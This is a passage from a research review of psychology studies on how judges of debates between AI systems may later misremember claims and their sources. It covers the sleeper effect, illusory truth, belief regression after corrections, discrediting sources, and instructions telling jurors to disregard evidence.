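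Talking with an AI also seems to harm memory more than reading what it writes does. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and the AI either kept to the facts or mixed in false claims. The participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Those who had talked with the misleading chatbot made the most false identifications and recognised the fewest true points. *Slip Through the Chat* reports that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but according to Hedrih that increase was too small to rule out chance.

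This experiment is modest evidence, because each group had 36 people and the test was immediate. But it is a reason to compare what judges remember under different debate protocols, since some let the judge question the systems and others have the judge read a finished transcript. Questioning the systems may help the judge find the truth during the debate but make it harder to remember afterwards where a claim came from.

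Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report impaired people's memory of the incident, but much less if they actively looked for errors or watched footage from an officer's body camera. A debate judge is already looking for errors, and an opponent helps by pointing them out. But the participants had an accurate account to compare with the report, while the engineer may know nothing about the bridges beyond what A and B have said.

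The way people use a chatbot may also affect how well they judge their own memory. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and wrote a witness statement with GPT. Some used the ordinary chatbot, and others used one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, the protocol group had a better sense of how accurately they remembered the robbery. In the ordinary chatbot group, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. The sample was very small and no group wrote without AI, so the study could not show whether either chatbot made memory worse.

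### Telling one AI from another

A debate judge may also have to remember which of two AI systems made a claim. In the closest available evidence, Metzger and colleagues estimated that people remembered the exact AI site for only 1% of the AI statements they recognised. According to the model, when participants correctly assigned a statement to an AI site, they chose the right one of the three about 34% of the time, and guessing would give 33%. No published experiment seems to have asked people to follow an argument between two AI systems and later say which system made each claim.

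The engineer would have a clue that Metzger and colleagues deliberately removed. Because A argued that the coating speeds corrosion, the engineer can infer that A probably cited the inspections of rusting bridges. That works only if they remember the debate and which side A took. It doesn't help with neutral facts that either side might have mentioned, such as the age of the bridges.

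## Does a distrusted message gain influence as its source is forgotten?

A distrusted message sometimes gains influence as its source is forgotten, but the gain is usually small and many experiments have failed to find it. It is most likely when people read strong arguments carefully and only afterwards learn why they should distrust them. Psychologists call this gain the sleeper effect, and they call the reason for distrust, such as an unreliable source, a discounting cue. They study the effect by asking for people's opinions soon after a message and again later.

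### The wartime films

During the Second World War, the US Army showed its soldiers films such as *The Battle of Britain* to explain the war and raise morale. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) compared soldiers who had seen a film with soldiers who had not. On some questions, the two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it, even though persuasion usually fades.

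Hovland and his co-authors offered four explanations. Later researchers mostly took up one of them, that some soldiers had discounted the film because they suspected propaganda, but then forgot its source sooner than its content. The study could not test this because it had no second source to compare with the Army.

### Gaining influence, or only losing it more slowly

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, distinguish two kinds of sleeper effect. Suppose an article raises readers' agreement with its conclusion by 20 points if they trust its source and by 5 points if they don't. If both figures are 5 points a month later, that is a relative sleeper effect. The distrusted article has kept more of its influence than the trusted one, but it is no more persuasive than it was at first. If the distrusted article's effect has instead grown from 5 points to 12, that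 is an absolute sleeper effect. The growth must also exceed any change among people who never read the article, since opinions can shift for other reasons.

Only the absolute effect would make a judge believe a rejected claim more than they did at the verdict. A relative effect could still mislead a judge who later compares the two sides from memory, because they would no longer find the better-supported claim more convincing.

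Neither definition covers a message that first pushes people away from its conclusion and then stops doing so. Psychologists call the initial push a boomerang effect. The engineer's drift from 15% to 40% would be a fading boomerang effect, not a sleeper effect, because the debate had first pushed the engineer down from 50%. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that forgetting the source could cause both sleeper effects and the fading of boomerang effects. Researchers who look only for sleeper effects may therefore miss some drift.

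### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) directly compared trusted and distrusted sources. Students in a history class at Yale read four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, each with its source named at the end. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, while others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

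The researchers asked for the students' opinions five days before the reading, straight after it and four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, but each had read four articles, which gave 244 cases. Straight after the reading, opinions had moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. The students had not ignored the distrusted articles, since they answered about 82% of the factual questions on them correctly, compared with 84% for the trusted ones.

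Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost influence, while the distrusted ones had kept theirs or gained a little. Kumkale and Albarracín estimated the gains on the four topics at 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. None of the gains was large enough to rule out chance.

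Most of the students could still name the sources. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the students remembered where the articles came from but had stopped connecting the source with the content.

### Reminding people who was speaking

If people have only stopped connecting a message with its source, reminding them of the source should make them discount the message again. Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested this in *Reinstatement of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change*. They played students a recorded talk in favour of lenient treatment for young offenders, and introduced the speaker either as a judge or as a man facing a criminal charge. Three weeks later, some students heard the introduction again before giving their opinions. The judge was again more persuasive than the other man among these students, but the difference had disappeared among those who had no reminder.

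Kumkale and Albarracín estimate that agreement with the distrusted speaker fell by 0.21 standard deviations among students who heard the reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who did not. Either change could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the reminder helped.

Naming the source more often may also help. In a 1972 experiment by Weber, which Kumkale and Albarracín include in their review, a message named its distrusted source either twice or 22 times. The number of mentions made no difference after three weeks, but after seven weeks the message with 22 mentions had lost 0.76 standard deviations of influence, while the one with two had lost none.

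For the engineer, a note saying that A had to argue against the coating would do the same job as the replayed introduction.

### Seven failures

Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, reported that about three-quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves treated the sleeper effect as established. But since the wartime film studies, no researcher had found a statistically significant rise in the influence of a message from a distrusted source. The published results were relative effects, which a decline in the trusted source's influence could explain. Gillig and Greenwald also objected that the wartime result came from only some of the opinion questions, and that the wartime researchers gave no rule for predicting which ones would show it.

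They then ran seven experiments of their own, with 656 people in total. Participants heard a talk on a health question, such as whether people should have a yearly medical check-up. They rated their opinions on a 15-point scale within about a day, and again 10 to 14 days later. In the first two experiments, the speaker was either a leading medical researcher or a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine.

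In the three experiments that compared trusted and distrusted sources, the trusted talks lost influence, while the influence of the distrusted ones stayed about the same. Across all seven experiments, people who had heard a distrusted talk hardly changed their opinions. The combined sample gave a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point.

Gillig and Greenwald distinguished discounting an argument, which means rejecting it because of who made it, from counterarguing, which means rejecting it because of what it claims. Among the half of participants who heard counterarguments a few minutes before the talk, even the relative effect disappeared, because the trusted talks no longer lost influence. The relative effect may therefore be more of a risk in consultancy, where no opponent supplies counterarguments, than in debate. But a debater's rebuttal comes after the argument, whereas these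 participants heard the counterarguments first.

### Getting the conditions right

*Empirical Tests of the Absolute Sleeper Effect Predicted from the Discounting-Cue Hypothesis* (Gruder et al., 1978) argued that most earlier experiments could not have produced an absolute effect. The effect requires a persuasive message and a discounting cue that completely cancels the message's influence at first. People must then stop associating the cue with the message while the message can still persuade them.

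In the main experiments, students read a 1,000-word magazine article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. In a note after the article, the editor said that its conclusion was false. Some versions of the article also contained pushy phrases, such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", to put readers off. Another article, used in the first experiment, argued against letting drivers turn right at a red light.

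The table gives Kumkale and Albarracín's estimates in standard deviations. The first column of numbers compares readers with people who read no message, and the second shows how much the readers' agreement had changed by the time of the later test.

| Article and discounting cue | Influence at first | Change by the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Four-day week, note calling the conclusion false | 0.40 | 0.05 |
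| Four-day week, pushy phrases | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Right turns, editor's note | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Four-day week, note restating the conclusion and calling it false | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Four-day week, pushy phrases and a note calling the conclusion false | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Four-day week, editor's note (first experiment) | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Four-day week, pushy phrases and a note restating the conclusion | −0.02 | 0.39 |

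The article's influence grew most where the cue had at first almost cancelled it, and only the last three gains were statistically significant. In the second experiment, no more than 6% of readers in any group could recall the cue at the later test.

Some of this pattern may come from chance variation in the first test. A group that happens to score low on the first test tends to score higher on the next, regardless of what its members remember. Kumkale and Albarracín found the same relationship across 26 data sets and acknowledged that it was "perhaps a statistical necessity".

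### Putting the cue before or after the message

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, 1988) noticed that Gruder and colleagues had put the discounting cue after the message, whereas most earlier researchers had put it first. They ran 16 computer-based experiments in which 478 people read many short messages about invented products or policy questions. Participants gave their opinions immediately or up to about 20 screens later. For the product messages, the distrusted source was the manufacturer and the trusted one was the magazine *Consumer Reports*.

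Of 26 tests for a sleeper effect, five were statistically significant, and in four of those the cue came after the message. Even these results were hard to repeat. In one experiment, product messages gained influence when people learned the source two screens later, but an almost exact repeat found no reliable gain.

The researchers then tried to build a sleeper effect step by step. Asking people to write down the best argument in each message made the messages more persuasive, but the source then made no difference, so there was no initial effect of distrust that could fade. When people also had to rate the source's trustworthiness, a small sleeper effect appeared. With longer and stronger messages, the source again made no difference. Finally, the researchers warned people at length about unreliable sources, and the messages' influence rose over the shorter delays and fell over the longer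 ones.

In a 17th experiment, they repeated Gruder and colleagues' study with the four-day-week article and the strongest cue. Six weeks later, they reached 294 of the 400 students by telephone and asked for their opinions again, as if for an unrelated survey. Students who read the editor's note after the article at first agreed with the article about as much as people who had not read it, but agreed significantly more six weeks later. When the note came first, the article persuaded students somewhat from the start, and its influence then fell slightly. Without a note, the article was the most persuasive at first but lost much of its influence.

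Half of the students who had read the article mentioned the experiment when the interviewer asked where they had recently come across information on the four-day week. Only 8.4% could recall what the editor's note had said. Many therefore remembered reading the article but had forgotten the reason for rejecting it.

In a debate, some cues come before the argument and others come after it. The engineer knows from the start that A has to argue against the coating, but hears B's rebuttal only after A has made the argument. If rebuttals work like the editor's note, they are the kind of cue most likely to wear off.

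### Three explanations

Researchers have mainly explained the sleeper effect in three ways:

- **Forgetting:** people lose the memory of the discounting cue but keep the memory of the message.
- **Dissociation:** people remember both, but the topic no longer brings the cue to mind. Hovland, Janis and Kelley wrote in 1953 that a person may "remember what was said without thinking about who said it".
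- **Differential decay:** the message and the cue push opinion in opposite directions, and the cue's push fades faster.

Pratkanis and colleagues proposed differential decay to explain why the timing of the cue matters. They drew on a 1959 study by Miller and Campbell, in which people read two opposing messages one after the other. The second message had more influence initially, but the first had more influence later. A discounting cue that comes last resembles the second message. When the cue comes first, people may argue with the message as they read and are more likely to store the message and its source together.

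The three accounts would have different consequences for the engineer. If the engineer has forgotten B's rebuttal, someone has to supply it again. If the engineer remembers the rebuttal but no longer connects it with A's claim, asking where the claim came from may be enough to restore the connection. Under differential decay, the engineer might remember the whole debate and still feel uneasy about the coating, because the impression left by the inspections has outlasted the one left by the rebuttal.

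The evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Pratkanis and colleagues argued that dissociation alone doesn't explain why timing should matter, although they allowed that a late cue might become separated from the message in memory more easily. The effect of Kelman and Hovland's reminder is consistent with dissociation, but replaying the introduction would also have reminded students who had completely forgotten the speaker.

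Hovland and Weiss rejected forgetting as an explanation because most students could name the sources. But they combined the recall results for all four topics, and Kumkale and Albarracín think that at best two of the topics showed a sleeper effect. In the 11 data sets that recorded memory for the cue, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered the cue. This suggests that memory plays a part, although no test can conclusively distinguish a lost memory from one a person cannot retrieve. For this reason, Kumkale and Albarracín consider the three accounts very similar.

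### Differential decay in numbers

Pratkanis and colleagues presented differential decay as a graph without an equation. One simple way to write it is:

P(t) = M·exp(−t/a) − C·exp(−t/b)

P(t) is the net effect on opinion after t weeks, compared with never having received the message. M is the message's initial effect, and C is the cue's initial effect in the opposite direction. The message's effect fades to about 37% of its initial size after a weeks, and the cue's effect does the same after b weeks.

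Suppose M and C are both 20 points, a is 6 weeks and b is 2 weeks. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from an experiment.

| Weeks | Message's push | Cue's push | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 16.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 3.3 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

At first the two pushes cancel out. The cue's push then fades faster than the message's, so the message has a net effect until its own push has faded too. The net effect peaks when both pushes are shrinking at the same rate, so that (M/a)·exp(−t/a) = (C/b)·exp(−t/b). Because M equals C, the peak comes at t = ln(a/b)/(1/b − 1/a) = ln 3/(1/3), or about 3.3 weeks, when the net effect is about 7.7 points.

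Without a discounting cue, C is zero and the formula becomes P(t) = 20·exp(−t/6). The effect starts at 20 points and only falls, reaching 11.5 after 3.3 weeks and 7.4 after six. A discounted message therefore never becomes more persuasive than the same message without a cue, though the gap between them narrows as the discount wears off.

The formula also shows why a weak cue produces little or no sleeper effect. If C is 10 points instead of 20, the message starts with a net effect of 10 and peaks at only 10.9, after about 1.2 weeks. The message has most of its influence from the start, and an experimenter would struggle to detect a rise of 0.9 points. If C is 20 but the cue fades as slowly as the message (b is also 6 weeks), the net effect stays at zero, so judges who remembered rebuttals as well as they remembered arguments would not become more persuaded over time.

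### How large and how dependable is the effect?

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The typical group that received a discounting cue had 27 people. That is too few to detect a small effect reliably, which helps explain why individual experiments disagreed. The table shows the average change in agreement from the first test to the later one, in standard deviations.

| Group | Average change |
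|---|---|
| Message with a trusted source or similar cue | −0.21 |
| Message without a cue | −0.11 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement with discounted messages rose slightly on average, but it also rose among people who had received no message, so the overall result is a relative sleeper effect. At first, people who received a discounting cue still agreed with the message 0.19 standard deviations more than people who received no message, so the cue only partly removed the message's influence.

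An absolute effect did appear when people were able and motivated to think about the message and the cue came after it. The average gain was 0.24 when people read the message more than once, 0.26 when the topic affected them personally and 0.25 when they already knew a lot about it. When the cue came last but people were less able or motivated, the average gains were between 0.05 and 0.11. When the cue came first, the average changes were between −0.06 and 0.02.

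Ability and motivation probably matter because people who think hard about strong arguments remember more of them. In a 1988 experiment, Mazursky and Schul asked some people to imagine driving a new car and write down their thoughts about each argument in an advertisement for it. Their agreement rose by 0.59 standard deviations after receiving a discounting cue, while agreement fell by 0.26 among people without these instructions. A conscientious debate judge is more like the first group. The effort that helps a judge reach a good verdict could also make the losing side's arguments easier to remember.

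A gain of 0.25 standard deviations is small to moderate. If judges' beliefs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this gain would raise their average belief in a discounted claim by 5 points, which could change a close verdict but would seldom reverse a firm one.

The estimate also depends heavily on one article, about the four-day week. Kumkale and Albarracín's list of studies contains ten datasets in which the cue came last and the topic affected readers personally. Eight of them used this article, either in Gruder and colleagues' experiments or in Pratkanis and colleagues' replication. Of the other two, one used an article on right turns and found no gain, while the other, a 2003 experiment by Kumkale and colleagues, found a gain of 0.47. Pratkanis and colleagues warned that the four-day-week article might be unusually well suited to producing a sleeper effect.

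Being told that a message is wrong may also wear off more than knowing that its source is unreliable. Notes saying that the message was wrong led to an average gain of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for distrusted sources. All the notes came after the message, which explains part of the difference, but distrusted sources revealed afterwards still led to a gain of only 0.09. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warning labels on fake news.

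Putting the cue first might not protect a judge. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, the average initial influence of a message was 0.29 standard deviations when the cue came early or readers had less ability or motivation, and 0.11 when the cue came late and readers were able and motivated. Adding the later gain of about 0.25 brings the second group to roughly 0.36, so both groups may end up similarly persuaded. This comparison is rough because it combines averages from different sets of studies.

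Kumkale and Albarracín found no sign that a longer delay made the effect larger or smaller. That is compatible with differential decay. In the worked example, the net effect rises and then falls between the second week and the sixth, but it stays between 6 and 8 points, so experiments at those delays would give similar results.

### When a trusted source makes a weak argument

A weak argument can gain influence over time if people remember that they trusted the person who made it. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) reported three experiments on this reverse case in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*. People at first discount the argument because it is weak, but they may later forget the weakness while still remembering the credible source.

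In the first two experiments, American students read about an invented party in a student election. Some read strong arguments, such as a plan to raise pay for students in campus jobs, from candidates with little relevant experience. Others read weak arguments, such as a plan to spend unused tuition fees on student government banquets, from experienced students of law and politics. The researchers directed each student's attention to either the arguments or the candidates. Both combinations left the students roughly neutral at first. The table shows how much their support for the party changed after about 45 minutes, on a scale from −5 to +5.

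| Experiment | What the students read | Attention on arguments | Attention on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (215 students) | Strong arguments, less credible candidates | +0.55 | −0.53 |
| First (215 students) | Weak arguments, credible candidates | −0.26 | +0.40 |
| Second (74 students) | Strong arguments, less credible candidates | +0.72 | +0.04 |
| Second (74 students) | Weak arguments, credible candidates | −0.46 | +0.50 |

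Support rose when students had concentrated on whichever part was favourable. In the second experiment, they also remembered more about that part. Those who had concentrated on the arguments later recalled an average of 2.7 of the four arguments and 0.9 of the four facts about the candidates, while the others recalled about two of each or slightly fewer. When the arguments and the candidates were both good or both bad, support did not change on average, because forgetting either part made little difference.

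Albarracín and colleagues concluded that what people remembered shaped their later opinions. But they tested memory only after asking for those opinions, and their data also fitted the opposite explanation, that people first change their minds and then recall facts that support the new view.

The third experiment used a week's delay and a real controversy. The researchers gave students in Turkey weak arguments for joining the European Union and attributed them to a professor. Support rose by 0.44 points among 40 students who had first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness, but by 0.02 among 42 who had not. It fell by 0.09 among 62 students who read nothing. The readers may not have fully discounted the arguments at first, since both groups of readers began with somewhat more support than the students who read nothing. Those differences could be due to chance, however.

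This suggests another way a debate judge's opinion could drift. Suppose B wins the debate about the coating with the fact about the sea, but also makes a poor argument that the coating will last 50 years. Three weeks later, the engineer may remember B as the reliable system and forget what was wrong with that argument. This could be more likely if the engineer concentrates on which AI deserves trust, but concentrating on the arguments instead could strengthen the ordinary sleeper effect.

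Albarracín and colleagues also suggest that the sleeper effect is a special case of failed source monitoring. They found no general rule that people forget sources faster than arguments. They went back to the data from the 2004 review and found an average gain of 0.13 when the description of the source was brief and no gain when it was long. People may remember a detailed description long enough to keep discounting the message.

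### Newer tests

New tests of the sleeper effect appear scarce, and no independent team seems to have repeated the reverse case. In a master's thesis, *Reviving the Sleeper Effect*, Riffat (2024) varied whether 200 online participants read a message once or twice, whether the cue came before or after it, and how credible the cue was. Participants' opinions did not change between the first test and a second one a week later.

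This is weak evidence against the effect. Riffat attributes the lack of change to having standardised the scores. Standardising scores separately at each test would set every average to zero and hide any overall rise. People who read the message once were also more persuaded than those who read it twice, the opposite of what one would expect if repetition strengthened the message.

Researchers nevertheless continue to build on the sleeper effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* used a 45-minute delay so that information people learned late about a source's credibility would no longer affect their judgments. That delay may be too short, because Albarracín and colleagues found changes after 45 minutes only when they had directed people's attention. In their Turkish experiment, readers whose attention was not directed showed almost no change after a week.

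## Does a claim stay rejected once it has been refuted?

After a claim is refuted, people usually continue to believe it less than they did at first, but some of their belief returns within weeks. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022), people believed 12% of a set of false claims just after reading why the claims were wrong, and 27% a month later.

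In most experiments on the sleeper effect, people learned only that a source was unreliable or that a conclusion was false. A debate judge usually also learns a specific reason to doubt the claim. B told the engineer that the coated bridges stood by the sea, which explains the rust regardless of who A was or which side it had to argue. But the engineer has also read A's claim several times, and may later recall it without recalling that the bridges were by the sea.

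### Repetition makes claims seem truer

People judge statements they have encountered before to be truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first such studies, in which Hasher and colleagues had people rate statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" and then rate some of them again two and four weeks later. People found repeated statements more believable than new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

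The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily people process something. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in everyday life. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often they were repeated.

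Debaters repeat claims often. In the six-turn format that Liu and colleagues used, A could state that the coating speeds corrosion in its opening, argument and rebuttal, and B would have to restate the claim to answer it.

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made statements seem truer whether or not people knew the facts. They included statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", to test researchers' long-held assumption that repetition could not make people believe something they knew to be false.

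Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this happens. In the first, people search their knowledge, and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the second, fluency comes first, and people search their knowledge only if the statement doesn't feel fluent. Suppose K is the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F the probability that fluency decides the answer when it gets the chance, and G the probability of guessing "true". The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

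Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

As an illustration, if K is 0.8, G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3, the first model predicts that errors rise from 11% to 13%, and the second predicts that they rise from 19% to 37%. If K is zero instead, both models predict a rise from 55% to 65%.

The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better, but later work favours the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) objected that the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine and assumed that people can recognise a falsehood as easily as a truth. With both problems fixed, the two models explained data from earlier experiments about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed to distinguish between the models, supported the knowledge-first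 model.

If that model is right, the engineer is fairly safe from the effect of repetition while they can recall the fact about the sea. But a fact heard once in a debate is much easier to forget than the name of the largest ocean. Once the engineer has forgotten it, K is close to zero and both models predict that the repeated claim will seem truer. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites evidence of the effect after as long as a month, so it can outlast the debate.

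### Reasoning with a claim one has rejected

A claim can also affect people's reasoning after they have accepted that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. To study it, researchers have people read a story containing a false detail, read a correction, and then answer questions about the events. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe one such story, in which the passengers in a minibus accident are first described as elderly and this is later corrected. A reader could accept the correction and still reason about the accident as if the passengers had been frail.

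One account of the effect is that people fail to retrieve the correction. The false detail comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, whereas remembering that it was wrong takes a deliberate search. The other account is that people fail to build the correction into their mental model of events. They know about the correction but still reason with a model that contains the false detail.

The engineer could make either mistake. They might see a rusting coated bridge and think of the inspections but not the sea. Or they might remember the sea but still picture the coating as causing rust, because they never worked out how B's point affected A's argument. A reminder would fix the first mistake, but the second would already be present when the debate ended, and the engineer would have to think the case through again to fix it.

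Debate offers some protection against the second mistake. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe a theory by Kendeou and O'Brien that people integrate a correction better when they have the misconception and the evidence against it in mind at the same time. B presents the two together by answering A directly, and also offers salt as another cause of the rust.

Some people who seem to show continued influence never believed the correction. Similarly, a judge who doesn't believe a refutation never discounts the claim. In the minibus experiment, more than 40% of those who remembered the correction thought it was untrue, and this group relied on the false detail about as much as people who had received no correction.

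### How much belief comes back

Swire-Thompson and colleagues asked 612 Americans to rate their belief in 16 false claims and 16 facts from 0 to 10. All but a control group of 202 then read a correction of each false claim and a confirmation of each fact. Each correction was about 57 words long and included the claim, the words "This is false", a reputable source and an explanation of why the claim was false. For example, one explanation was that the type of mercury in vaccines leaves the body quickly. The participants rated their belief again straight away and a month later.

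The researchers measured how far belief returned with an index:

b = (d − i)/(p − i)

Here p is a person's belief before the correction, i is their belief immediately after it, and d is their belief after the delay. An index of 0 means the correction kept its full effect, and 1 means belief returned to where it started. The engineer who went from 50% to 15% during the debate and drifted to 40% afterwards would have an index of 25/35, or about 0.71.

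About 78% of the participants had an index between 0 and 1. Another 12% believed the false claims even less after a month, while 10% believed them more than they had at the start. Belief in the confirmed facts also moved back towards its original level. Among false claims and facts that people had been similarly unsure about, the average index was 0.49 for the false claims and 0.37 for the facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Forgetting may therefore undo a change of mind in either direction, so a judge could lose confidence in the winner's points as well as regain belief in the loser's.

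Other studies show that corrections weaken over time. In *You don't have to tell a story!*, corrections had less effect on people's reasoning after a delay, and average scores on a memory test fell from 0.81 to 0.62. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* cites a 2017 study in which belief in corrected myths returned more after longer delays and among older people.

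*Debriefing works* reports a more encouraging result. About 1,500 people rated the truth of invented news stories and later learned that the stories were fake. At a follow-up, their average rating had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6, and they found the old stories less believable than fake ones they had not seen before. But the first rating came before the debriefing, so belief may have dropped further right after it and then partly recovered by the follow-up.

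### Losing the "false" tag

One explanation for why people return to believing a refuted claim is that they store it with a mental tag marking it as false, and later retrieve the claim without the tag. Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested this by also asking participants whether they had been told that each claim was true or false. The table shows the percentage of all ratings of false claims in which participants believed the claim, broken down by what they remembered being told.

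| What people remembered being told | Believed the claim immediately | Believed it a month later |
|---|---|---|
| That it was false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Unsure | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| That it was true | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| Total | 11.7% | 27.4% |

The whole increase came from people who no longer remembered the correction properly. In 78% of the cases where people later thought a claim was true, they had correctly identified it as false straight after the correction. In König and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, many readers had probably never noticed the note about ChatGPT.

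People who still remembered that a claim was false hardly ever went back to believing it. Some of them must have forgotten the explanation by then, so remembering the verdict alone may be enough to keep a claim rejected. This is a reason for debate judges to worry more about forgetting the verdict than the details behind it.

However, the figures may exaggerate the effect of forgetting. Someone who had forgotten the correction could have answered the memory question by asking themselves whether the claim seemed true. Their belief would then have produced the false memory rather than resulted from it.

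Early work by Skurnik and colleagues raised the more serious worry that repeating a claim to deny it might eventually make people believe it more than they did before the correction, if they forget the tag but still find the claim familiar. Psychologists call this a familiarity backfire effect. It would be a problem for debate, because B cannot easily refute a claim without repeating it.

Later studies have mostly not found this effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that corrections did not increase reliance on false claims, even after a week. By then the corrections had weakened and no longer reliably affected people who had first seen the claim in the correction. Kemp et al. (2024) conclude that repeating a false claim can help or harm a correction, depending on how the claim is repeated and how well people link the two in memory. B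 therefore has little reason to avoid naming the claim it is answering, as long as the judge remembers the answer.

### Attacking the source or the claim

Refuting a claim works somewhat better than discrediting its source, at least in the first few minutes. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), 292 people each read five invented news articles. In one, a researcher said that a blood-pressure drug also treated the symptoms of menopause. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then called the claim false, revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, did both, or did not respond. A control version omitted the claim.

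After a one-minute word puzzle, people answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, such as whether health insurance should pay for the drug. The last column shows the share of the claim's influence that each response removed, calculated as the drop from the unchallenged score divided by the 2.76-point gap between the unchallenged and control versions.

| Version of the article | Reliance on the claim (0 to 10) | Influence removed |
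|---|---|---|
| Claim unchallenged | 6.87 | – |
| Source discredited | 5.17 | 62% |
| Claim refuted | 4.62 | 82% |
| Both | 4.17 | 98% |
| No claim (control) | 4.11 | – |

The refutation was not very detailed. The gynaecologist said the claim was "just entirely false" on the overall evidence, which is more like an expert's verdict than like B's point about the sea.

A second experiment, with 564 people, compared two ways of discrediting a source. When the source was a person, mentioning a conflict of interest reduced reliance on the claim from 6.63 to 5.09, and mentioning a record of false statements reduced it to 4.71. When the source was a media outlet, the two methods were about equally effective. Neither method eliminated the claim's influence.

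Telling the engineer that A had to argue against the coating is more like revealing a conflict of interest than questioning A's ability. The difference may matter. In a 2018 experiment described by Ecker and colleagues, revealing a scientist's conflict of interest reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims did, while calling the scientist sloppy had no effect.

Discrediting a source also affects belief in its other claims. In the second experiment, people's belief in new claims by the same person fell from 5.86 to 4.60 after they learned that the person had a conflict of interest. The engineer might likewise dismiss a true and useful point that A made about the bridges. A rebuttal, by contrast, targets only the claim that is wrong.

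The experiments left people little time to forget, and Ecker and colleagues did not test either method after a longer delay. They warn that the effect of discrediting a source may not last, because it depends on people remembering the source.

### Telling jurors to disregard evidence

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it, which relies on their ability to set information aside. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it supported, and the judge's instruction did not fully remove this effect.

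The remaining effect was small but consistent, according to the analysis quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*. For evidence that favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained the evidence illegally.

The reason given for rejecting a claim may explain part of this. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes research in which mock jurors were told that a wiretap was inadmissible, either because it was unreliable or because it was illegal. Those told it was unreliable convicted less often. An illegal recording may still be accurate, so some jurors probably could have ignored it but saw no good reason to. A debate judge who hears a sound rebuttal is more like the jurors who were told the recording was unreliable.

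Sandberg and colleagues tried to improve on the standard instruction. In their first experiment, 322 people read about a fatal shooting in a bar and learned of the defendant's old conviction, which they were supposed to ignore. The researchers tested four measures:

- asking jurors at the start to commit to disregarding inadmissible evidence
- asking them for advice to give future jurors
- explaining that old convictions say little about a new case
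- having the defence lawyer question why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction

Only the combination of all four had a significant effect. An estimated 60% of people who received all of them voted not guilty, compared with 48% of those who received none.

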